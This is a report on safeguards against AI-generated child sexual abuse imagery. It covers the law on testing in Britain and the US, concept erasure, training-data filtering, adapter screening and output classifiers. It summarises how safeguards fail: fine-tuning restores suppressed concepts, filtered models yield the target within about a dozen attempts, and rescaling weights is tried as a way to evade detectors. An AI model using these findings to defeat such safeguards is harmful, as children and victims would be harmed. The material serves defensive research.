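CSAM is illegal in most countries. The table shows who may carry out each step in the United States, according to Kale and colleagues, and which methods from earlier sections depend on that step.

| Step | Methods that need it | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the material and train on it | Subtraction, most resistance training, tests of deliberate re-adaptation | Generally no | Yes | Yes |
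| Generate the material | MACE, direct tests of any method | No | No | Yes |

Hotlines such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation receive reports of CSAM and help get it removed. They can give developers hashes, short codes that identify a known image without reproducing it. Developers can use hashes to find illegal images in a training set, but not to train a suppression adapter.

Subtraction is the hardest method to build lawfully, since the developer needs the illegal images and must train a model to produce more of them. In Britain the adapter could become illegal too. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes information in electronic form, so an adapter file seems to qualify. A developer might invoke the Act's defence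 for acts done to prevent crime, but that defence applies only to this offence, so the developer would need a separate legal basis for the training images.

IMMA, meta-unlearning, GIFT and Patronus face the same obstacle, because they train on examples of the content that a later user might try to restore. Kale and colleagues recommend that developers work with hotlines or law enforcement to get limited, secure access for this purpose. They say that a hotline still couldn't generate images to check the result, and that law enforcement could but may lack the money or technical expertise.

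Methods that need only a concept's name, such as ESD, LECO and SPM, avoid most of this but may still carry some legal risk. A developer could in principle decode the partly denoised latents from ESD's training into noisy pictures. The 2026 Act's rules on court orders to delete images treat stored data that can be converted into a photograph as a photograph. A lawyer would need to judge whether a partly denoised latent counts under the child abuse offences, but never having decoded it may not be a complete defence.

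Training that uses only a concept's name also works best on prompts close to that name, so a developer has to test many specific descriptions. The law forbids that test for CSAM.

### Two lawful concepts and one illegal image

Removing every illegal picture from the training data would not guarantee that a model cannot produce one. A model that has separately learned to draw children and adult sexual content may be able to combine the two, which Kale and colleagues call concept fusion.

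An experiment with harmless attributes showed that image models can generate a combination missing from their training pictures. The researchers trained small flow-matching models from scratch on photographs of faces, using 4,000 pictures of people with a given hair colour and no glasses, plus a varying number of pictures of people with glasses and a different hair colour. No training picture showed the given hair colour together with glasses. With 750 pictures of people wearing glasses, about 0.1% of the generated pictures showed a blond person wearing them. With 1,000, the rate was 1.5%.

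A second test casts doubt on whether a developer could rely on staying below that threshold. The target was black hair with glasses, and Kale and colleagues used a sampling procedure meant to bring out that combination. It appeared in 9% of pictures after training on 64 pictures of glasses, and in 27% after training on 250. They conclude that a model can do far more than it tends to do. The two tests differed in both hair colour and sampling, so they don't show how much each contributed to the difference in results. Still, a low rate under ordinary sampling is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability to produce a combination.

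A developer can respond by suppressing one of the two concepts altogether. Nudity is the more likely choice, because suppressing it removes some life drawing, classical sculpture and medical illustration from what the model can produce, while suppressing children removes family scenes, schoolbook illustrations and much else. The protection then lasts only as long as nudity stays suppressed, and in the experiments with anime pictures, nudity returned after harmless training.

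The alternative is to prevent only the combination, which is harder than it sounds. Let a be a layer's input when the first concept is present and b its input for the second, and suppose that the input for both together is a + b. An edit that leaves each concept alone must satisfy ΔW a = 0 and ΔW b = 0. But then

ΔW(a + b) = ΔW a + ΔW b = 0

so the edit leaves the layer's response to the combination alone too. This holds for any linear edit of a single layer, whether the developer subtracts an adapter or adds one, and at any rank or edit strength.

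A whole network can get around this because it has nonlinear functions between its layers. Let p and q measure how strongly each concept is present, from 0 to 1, and suppose some unit in the network computes max(0, p + q − 1). The unit outputs 0 when only one concept is present and 1 when both are, so an adapter in a later layer could use its output to cancel only the combination. A real network may also have a separate feature for the combination, which a linear edit could target directly. Suppressing only the combination is therefore possible in principle, but training has to find or create such a signal, and later fine-tuning could destroy it.

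There is little evidence that anyone can reliably build and test these methods for illegal images. Kale and colleagues say that methods for obstructing fine-tuning on two concepts together, while allowing it on either one alone, are largely unexplored. They mention designs that keep sensitive data in a separate store that the developer can detach, and others that identify the concepts behind each output. The separate stores depend on sorting sensitive pictures correctly, may lower quality on harmless subjects, and work poorly for pictures that belong both inside and outside the store, such as medical images of children. Kale and colleagues also suggest looking for the neurons that let a model combine the two concepts and weakening them, but they report no experiment on this.

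Experiments on ordinary objects give some reason for doubt. When Saha and colleagues erased "blue couch", a combination of two harmless concepts, the models also lost the ability to draw a blue chair. None of the methods they tested was built to protect the separate parts of a combination, so a method designed to do that might do better.

### How strong a guarantee is enough?

Kale and colleagues list resilience to harmful fine-tuning, reliable erasure and concept fusion as open problems. They say that strategies against harmful low-rank adapters in particular are lacking. Zheng and Yeh tested IMMA against such adapters and largely blocked the relearning of ten objects, so the claim is a little too strong unless it means that no strategy is dependable.

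On erasure, they argue that CSAM calls for exact unlearning, a strict guarantee that the illegal images have no effect on the model's output. The standard way to get this is to retrain from scratch without those images, which can be prohibitively expensive. Concept erasure can at best support a probabilistic claim, and hostile prompts can defeat it.

Even a probabilistic claim requires a large test, which shows how far apart the two standards are. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one picture in a million will fail, testers need about three million pictures without a failure.

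Exact unlearning guarantees that certain pictures had no influence on a model, but not that the model can't produce CSAM, which is what a developer would most like to promise. The models in the glasses experiment met the exact unlearning standard because they were trained on no examples of the combination, yet some of them produced it in more than a quarter of their pictures. Exact unlearning could still ensure that a model hasn't learned from photographs of a particular victim, which is a serious benefit. Guaranteeing that a model can't produce CSAM would require a further result about how it combines concepts, and Kale and colleagues call for formal guarantees about what a model is able to generate.

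Partial suppression is still worth having if it stops some people from producing abuse images, provided the developer describes it as a reduction.

### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let selected organisations test models directly, by giving authorised testers a legal defence. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that developers could not establish when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix worked, because testing was either illegal or legally risky. The defence would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

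Ministers decide who may test. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates, and the memorandum adds government departments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped shape the law, expects ministers to authorise a small number of organisations.

The memorandum allows ministers to attach conditions to each authorisation, and to change, suspend or withdraw it. They can also charge fees to recover their costs and make a breach of conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. The memorandum leaves the detailed conditions for later. A group of experts is to help design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect the wellbeing of the researchers, who would have to look at some of the results.

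The bill became law on 29 April 2026, but that did not by itself permit anyone to test. The government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the testing defence as a delegated power, so ministers must first make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament have to approve in draft. Ministers then have to authorise particular testers. It isn't clear whether any regulations exist yet. Until regulations are in force and a developer holds an authorisation, the ordinary offences still apply to its tests.

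Other parts of the Act are taking effect in stages. A second group of provisions took effect on 29 June 2026, but many offences still had no start date, according to Datalaw, a legal training company. The official text from late August lists the image-generator offence as not yet in force. According to the factsheet, this offence targets people who optimise models to produce CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers.

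What suppression researchers may do depends largely on what counts as testing. The memorandum defines it as investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology could be used that way. Generating pictures from a suppressed model clearly fits. Retraining the model on illegal images to see whether the suppression holds might fit, since it shows what the model could be used for. Training an adapter in order to subtract it is harder to describe as testing. In the House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government said it hoped companies would use the defence to "identify weaknesses and design out harmful outputs". Unless the regulations go further, they may let developers measure a weakness directly but limit them to name-only methods for fixing it.

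AISI and Thorn have also published a safety protocol, which is separate from the law and doesn't give anyone permission to test. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes the protocol as practical guidance for developers and hosting platforms, including on how to act on test results. AISI also acknowledges that checking a base model before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly when people run the weights on their own machines. An authorised test that covers only the released weights would have the same limitation as the exposure rates in earlier sections.

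### The position in the United States

Kale and colleagues describe no comparable route for American developers. Deliberately generating CSAM is illegal in the United States, even to test a safeguard. They write that developers currently either test with harmless substitutes or avoid such testing entirely, and they urge policymakers to create a secure way for vetted institutions to evaluate models.

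Kale and colleagues looked for model or system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses and risks, for 14 widely used image and video generators. They found cards for nine, and only those for OpenAI's two Sora video models reported evaluations aimed at CSAM. The cards for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, both open-weight, reported none. Developers who reported no evaluations may still have tested their models or added safeguards, but outsiders have no published results to check.

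### What harmless substitutes can show

A proxy concept is a harmless concept that researchers study in place of one they can't lawfully or ethically generate. Hair colour and glasses, for instance, are proxies for the combination problem, and adult nudity is a common proxy for sexual content in general. With a proxy, researchers can collect pictures, train on them, attack the suppressed model, look at the results and publish them, all of which the law otherwise rules out.

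Failure on a harmless proxy is better evidence of how a method would handle CSAM than success is. If a method can't stop a model from combining two harmless attributes, there is little reason to trust it to suppress CSAM. It might still work, though, because glasses are easy to add to a face and the illegal combination might be harder for a model to learn.

Good results on a proxy are less informative because concepts differ so much. ESD suppressed French horns far better than churches, and IMMA was far better at blocking the relearning of French horns than of nudity. A developer who had tested only French horns would have greatly overestimated how well these methods worked on churches or nudity, so a rate measured on a proxy shouldn't be quoted as an estimate for CSAM.

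Training a model to resist relearning a lawful proxy, such as adult nudity, may also fail to protect against relearning illegal content. Methods such as IMMA are designed to block one target while leaving the model able to learn other things. The more selective they are, the less reason there is to expect protection against content they were not trained to block.

A proxy closer to the real target would make the results more relevant, but the law limits how close it can be. The 2026 Act makes it an offence to possess realistic pornographic images of a person who is, or pretends to be, under 16. According to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), the offence takes effect on 6 November 2026 and covers AI-generated images that a reasonable person would take to show real people. People with a legitimate reason to possess an image have a defence, but a researcher who presented adults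 as children in a test set would have to rely on it.

Researchers could still learn a good deal about preventing combinations by using harmless proxies. They could try to stop a model from drawing dogs in hats while it continues to draw dogs, hats and cats in hats. They could then fine-tune it on dogs alone, on hats alone and on separate pictures of both, and test after each whether it draws dogs in hats again. If it does so after training on hats alone, combination-only suppression would be a poor basis for promising that a model won't produce CSAM. If it doesn't, it would be worth repeating the experiment on harmless pairs that are harder to separate, and eventually asking an authorised tester to check the real case.

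## What can a developer who releases weights rely on?

Developers who release weights can reduce accidental output and casual misuse, but no measure available to them reliably stops a determined user. Filtering the training data and suppressing concepts before release both shape the weights, and fine-tuning can undo either. After release, hosting sites can screen adapters and check generated images, but only those uploaded to or generated on their sites.

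### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave certain pictures out of the training data. Leaving out CSAM alone isn't enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately (concept fusion), so child safety organisations also recommend removing children from datasets that contain adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev et al., 2025) tested how much protection this gives.

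They define security as a game with four steps:

1. The adversary alters the model M with some procedure T, such as fine-tuning, to get M′ = T(M). Someone who only writes prompts uses a procedure that changes nothing.
2. The adversary draws a prompt and starting noise from a distribution of their choice.
3. The altered model generates a picture.
4. The adversary wins if the picture has the properties they wanted.

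If each attempt wins with probability r, then n independent attempts produce at least one win with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Let Q_α be the smallest n for which this probability reaches α. The developer wants

t₁ + t₂Q_α ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to generate and judge one picture, and t_max is a period the developer considers long enough, for example 20 years.

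Even a low failure rate gives a developer little assurance by this standard. If one picture in a thousand shows the unwanted content, an adversary needs 2,995 attempts for a 95% chance of getting it, which takes about four hours at five seconds per picture. Creţu and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model is secure only if t₁ is very large, so that altering the model costs about as much as training one from scratch. Pham and colleagues' definitions of safety, by contrast, cover only prompts and assume that the weights stay fixed.

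Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as the proxy concept in their experiments. Children were the concept to filter out, and glasses stood in for sexual content, which would remain in the training data. The researchers trained models of the Stable Diffusion 1.x design, with and without filtering, on two public datasets, CC3M (2.3 million pictures) and LAION-Face (34.3 million).

Automatic filtering missed many pictures of children. The best of more than 20 automatic detectors found 93.9% of the children in a sample from CC3M, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. Filtering with it removed 27.2% of CC3M and still left an estimated 9,800 or more pictures of children. In LAION-Face, where the same detector found only 87.3% of the children, about 519,000 pictures of children remained. Running the best methods on a dataset of billions would take 10 to 476 years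 on one machine, though a developer can divide some of that work among many machines.

People recruited online then judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses and how old the child looked. The table gives the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success and how much the child's apparent age differed from that in the unfiltered model's pictures.

| Model | Attempts, CC3M | Attempts, LAION-Face | Age difference, CC3M | Age difference, LAION-Face |
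|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, prompts from a template | 12 | 9 | +7.9 years | +7.3 years |
| Filtered, prompts improved by a program | 9 | 7 | +6.5 years | +6.6 years |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned on ordinary pictures of children | One more than unfiltered | Same as unfiltered | +2.6 years | +3.3 years |

Twelve attempts correspond to a success rate of about 23% per picture, so even the better-protected model often produced the filtered combination. The age difference is still a real effect, and fine-tuning removed only part of it.

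Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well on larger datasets, where more missed pictures remain. The lower numbers for LAION-Face fit that prediction, but that dataset also consists entirely of pictures with faces, and its filter was less effective, so size may not be the main reason.

They also adapted filtered and unfiltered models to draw particular children. Filtering made no significant difference to whether raters recognised the child or saw glasses. This test used ten pictures per child for each model and five raters, so it could have missed a modest effect.

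Filtering had side effects on related subjects. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, and both filtered models drew older-looking women when prompted for a mother. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems and caused others.

### When the filter is perfect

A better detector would not solve the problem for open weights. Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect training-data filter by testing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon released in November 2022, after the model was trained. The model did not produce the character when given its name or any of 20 written descriptions, each tried five times. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures of Sprigatito, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts.

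The name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, which might have helped, so they repeated the test with the letters shuffled. Training only the image network taught the model the character, but the model couldn't reliably add glasses. When they also trained the text encoder, the model added them in 85 of 100 attempts.

The test shows that users can later add a concept that was absent from the training data, which is what most adapters are for. However, a cartoon cat is easy to teach a model that can already generate cats and Pokémon, and one author judged all the pictures. The experiment in *Opt-In Art* had a similar result, with a model trained on photographs learning painting styles from a few dozen paintings.

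Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models no protection. That is fair for users willing to fine-tune, but someone who downloads the filtered model and only prompts it faces the same modest obstacle as a customer of a closed service.

### Why filtering did better in a language model

*Deep Ignorance* reports a much more favourable result. Its researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. They could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

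The difference may come from how much a user has to restore through retraining. A character or a painting style is mostly one appearance, which an image model can combine with poses, lighting and objects it can already generate. Technical expertise consists of many separate facts and procedures, and training a model on some of them doesn't restore the rest.

The two papers also measure success differently. An adversary generating images needs only one good picture and can discard the other eleven in a batch of twelve. *Deep Ignorance* measured average performance on questions about the subject, so an occasional right answer adds little to the score. The same language model could give one right answer in twelve attempts and still score poorly on average.

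Another difference is that *Deep Ignorance* filtered the training data for the entire model, while Creţu and colleagues, in their main experiments, trained the image network on filtered data but kept a ready-made text encoder that had already learned about children elsewhere. The encoder's prior knowledge seems to matter, because with the shuffled name, combining the new character with glasses required training the encoder too. Pictures that slipped past the filter probably helped as well, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on no pictures of Sprigatito.

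No experiment has distinguished between these explanations. Until one does, the language-model result only weakly supports filtering as a durable safeguard in an image model, at least for concepts that a user can teach with a small set of pictures.

### Suppression before release

Black Forest Labs combined filtering with suppression for its open-weight FLUX.1 Kontext. According to its model card, the company removed explicit pictures from the training data, worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known CSAM, and fine-tuned the model in several rounds to inhibit unwanted output. Outside evaluators tested whether successive versions would produce CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery, using text prompts and uploaded pictures. The company says the released version resisted these attempts better than similar open-weight models.

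The card for the open-weight FLUX.2 describes much the same process, and its tests also combined several uploaded pictures. Such outside testing is better evidence than a developer's own assurance. The card also goes further than the one for the original FLUX.1, in which Kale and colleagues found no evaluation aimed at CSAM.

Testing with prompts and uploaded pictures shows only how the model behaves as released, not after fine-tuning. The company also compares the model with others instead of reporting a failure rate, so a reader can't tell how often the released model fails.

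A developer could fill this gap with fairly little compute by fine-tuning the release version on several harmless datasets and publishing the exposure rate before and after. In Kim and colleagues' tests with anime pictures, the exposure rate for suppression adapters was several times higher after fine-tuning than before, so a release note that gave only the earlier rate would mislead anyone planning to customise the model. Resistance training may slow deliberate re-adaptation, but a developer would have to state the largest attack the model withstood.

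Suppression is easier to maintain on a company's own servers. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing the SPM paper, that the adapter-sharing site Civitai uses a form of concept suppression in its web-based image generator. The generator's users can't detach an adapter or load the original weights.

### Screening adapters by their response to noise

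Hosting sites can act against harmful adapters even if the base model's developer can't. For most content, sites can lawfully check an adapter by looking at its output, but they can't do this for CSAM, and uploaders' descriptions are unreliable. Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT, Boston University and Thorn therefore developed Gaussian probing, which examines how an adapter changes a model's internal activity without generating an image.

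The auditor loads the adapter onto its base model and feeds in random noise without a prompt. The model runs its usual denoising steps, and the program records the activations H in a few chosen layers. It never decodes the result into a picture. Averaging over T steps and m samples of noise gives a fixed-length description of the adapter:

Φ = (1/mT) Σ_j Σ_t H⁽ᵗ⁾(ν_j)

where ν_j is the j-th noise sample. A simple classifier, trained on adapters of known content, then sorts new ones by their Φ. (In Britain, the legal question about undecoded latents in ESD's training would seem to arise here too.)

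The test used roughly 1,000 harmless and adult adapters from Civitai, and CSAM-specialised adapters, which stayed with authorised organisations. The method identified every CSAM adapter, but the samples were small. The last column gives the highest miss rate that would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence if the sample were random.

| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Missed | Possible miss rate |
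|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | up to 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 0 | up to 8% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 74 | 0 | up to 4% |

For the two Stable Diffusion models, the classifier misclassified fewer than 1% of harmless adapters as CSAM adapters. For FLUX.1 [dev], it misclassified 4.2% of harmless adapters and 1.9% of adult ones as CSAM adapters. Security and computing constraints limited the FLUX test to four noise samples per adapter, versus 512 for the other models, which may explain some of the extra errors. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that some of the flagged adult adapters may have been trained on illegal material.

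False alarms matter a lot on a large hosting site. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploaded adapters are illegal and the classifier catches them all. If it also flags 4.2% of the rest, it raises about 4,200 false alarms, and only about 2% of its flags are correct. The classifier could still reduce the number of adapters to review by more than 95%, but a site couldn't reasonably delete files or report users based on a flag alone.

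The researchers also tested whether rescaling an adapter's weights would hide it from detection. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen adult adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). The AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832 for a classifier that read the raw weights, but stayed above 0.92 for Gaussian probing. The researchers leave other kinds of manipulation to later work. The method covers only adapters trained directly on the harmful content, not merged models or combinations of separately harmless adapters.

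### Reading an adapter's weights

Africa and colleagues propose a cheaper check that doesn't run the model at all. An idealised adapter trained on one subject has the form

ΔW = γwaᵀ

so that its effect on an input x is γ(aᵀx)w. The vector a determines which inputs trigger the adapter, w is the signal it adds, and γ is its strength. SPM's suppression adapter has the same form, with r in place of a and s in place of γw.

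The singular value decomposition of ΔW recovers the direction of w as the leading left singular vector, u₁. Changing γ doesn't alter u₁. Real adapters have a higher rank, but u₁ still captures their strongest change. The researchers compute u₁ for a set of attention layers, join the results into one long vector and train a classifier on it.

The direction has no fixed sign, since a decomposition can reverse the signs of w and a together. An adapter that adds a concept should therefore have the same fingerprint as its exact negative. This is useful for screening, because a user can turn one into the other by changing the sign of the edit strength.

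Africa and colleagues used the apparent age of faces as a proxy for CSAM. They trained 300 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on synthetic faces of adults, youths or children, and their classifier distinguished the three groups of adapters with an AUROC of 0.993. Results for Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 [schnell] were similar. When they applied the Stable Diffusion 1.5 age classifier to 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, it never assigned an age group with more than 70% confidence.

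The fingerprint also still worked when the researchers hid the age behind a trigger word. AUROC fell to 0.83 overall but stayed at 0.96 for children. (The paper gives chance as 0.33, which is right for accuracy with three groups, but chance for AUROC is 0.5.) Adding random noise as large as the weights barely reduced AUROC. Two other evasion methods were moderately effective, and the researchers withhold their details.

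The AUROC of 0.993 is for detecting age, not CSAM. An adapter trained on family photographs would correctly be classified as a child adapter, so a site would need separate evidence of sexual content. The fingerprint hasn't been tested on adapters that combine the two, or on adapters that change only the text encoder. Each base model also needs its own classifier.

The fingerprint scored higher than Gaussian probing on the age test (0.993 to 0.967) but slightly lower at sorting adapters into seven broader subjects (0.976 to 0.986). Using both raised the seven-subject score to at least 0.993. A site could run the fingerprint on every upload, since it needs no graphics processor, and reserve Gaussian probing for a second check.

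Neither method can examine a file that the auditor doesn't have, so both miss adapters that people train and use at home or exchange privately. Police could use these methods on seized files, but a developer can't use them to control copies of its model. A developer can, however, train a set of harmless adapters for each new base model and give hosting sites a classifier that works for that model, so that screening doesn't start months after release.

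### Checking finished pictures

A classifier can also examine pictures after a model has made them. The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced one for CSAM on 16 November 2026. Unlike hash matching, it can flag new images because it looks for visual signs of abuse. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* explains that it also estimates whether a picture was AI-generated.

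OpenAI's own evaluations found that reviewers would have 48% fewer images to examine but would still see about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image would so be about 1.9 times (1/0.52) as likely to be abusive as before, which matches the company's claim of "about twice". In a test on images from real use, reviewers confirmed 72% of the alerts as new abuse material, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*. There are no independent results yet.

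Vetted organisations can use the classifier for free through OpenAI's servers. People still have to review what it flags, and OpenAI won't provide it to individual developers without training in such reviews, according to UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*. A company that publishes weights could use it to protect a hosted demonstration or an image-sharing site, but not to catch pictures made on a private computer, because nobody sends those to be checked.

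### What hosting sites had in place

Even simple safeguards are rare on public tools. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Spaces, the small web applications that users run on the hosting site Hugging Face. In June 2026, the researchers tested the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces by giving each an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to undress them. Seven of the nine complied.

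The test, which involved no fine-tuning or clever wording, shows that a person with no technical skill could often get this result from a popular tool. It doesn't give a failure rate for suppression, because the audit doesn't establish which of the nine models had suppression applied.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% had code to check the output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. These figures exclude any moderation outside a Space's own code.

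The researchers then ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week to learn what people ask for. The Spaces recorded requests but returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 53, concerned a minor. The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use. That claim is too strong, since a few Spaces over one week may not represent the whole site, but the percentages are high enough that a developer of an editing model should expect such requests.

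Some of this can be fixed. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space, an app hosted on Hugging Face, will undress a subject, and ran it on the platform. By then, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan (2026), the senior minority-party member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had written to Hugging Face about press reports of the audit and raised concerns about how the company protects women and children. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the deepfake models Transformer had identified.

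### The European prohibition

From 2 December 2026, an addition to the EU's AI Act will prohibit some of these tools. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban covers AI systems designed to create non-consensual intimate content and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating it. The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM, and it applies both to companies that develop such systems and to people who use them to make intimate content of real people. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July.

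The second part of the ban matters most to a developer who doesn't intend to build an undressing tool but may release a model that can act as one. "Reasonable safeguards" is a looser standard than a guarantee. A developer could try to meet it by filtering data, having outsiders test the suppression, and adding checks to any service the developer runs. It is unclear whether regulators will accept suppression that harmless fine-tuning can weaken.

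It is also unclear how far the ban applies to a developer who publishes only weights. The AI Act distinguishes models from systems, and a model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. Whoever builds a Space on the model therefore seems more directly exposed than the company that trained it. A developer who also offers a demo or a ready-to-run application probably can't rely on that distinction.

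### What a developer can claim

The table lists the claims that the evidence supports. Accidental output means that the user gets an unwanted picture without asking for it. Casual misuse means that the user asks for one, using the released model or a public tool. A determined user is willing to fine-tune, edit the weights or look for another model.

| Measure | Accidental output | Casual misuse | Determined user |
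|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Probably less frequent | Takes more attempts, though perhaps only a dozen | Little or no protection after fine-tuning |
| Suppression merged into the weights | Less frequent on the tested prompts, until someone retrains the model | Blocks many direct requests | At best a delay, and none if the original weights are public |
| Resistance training | No separate benefit shown | No separate benefit shown | A delay against the attacks tested |
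| Screening uploaded adapters | No effect on the base model | Harmful adapters may be harder to find on sites that screen | No effect on private files |
| Checking pictures on a hosted service | Catches some before delivery | Catches some before delivery | No effect on the user's own computer |

The evidence for the entry on filtering and accidental output is thin. It comes mainly from Stable Diffusion 2.0 having a lower exposure rate than version 1.4, but those two models differ in more than their filtering.

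A developer can make a fairly strong public claim about suppression if the claim is specific. The developer would report the exposure rate, the prompts used, the names of the outside testers, and the rate after harmless fine-tuning on named kinds of data. They would also state how much deliberate retraining the testers tried and whether the unsuppressed weights are available anywhere. No measure in the table can support a claim that the model cannot produce such images.
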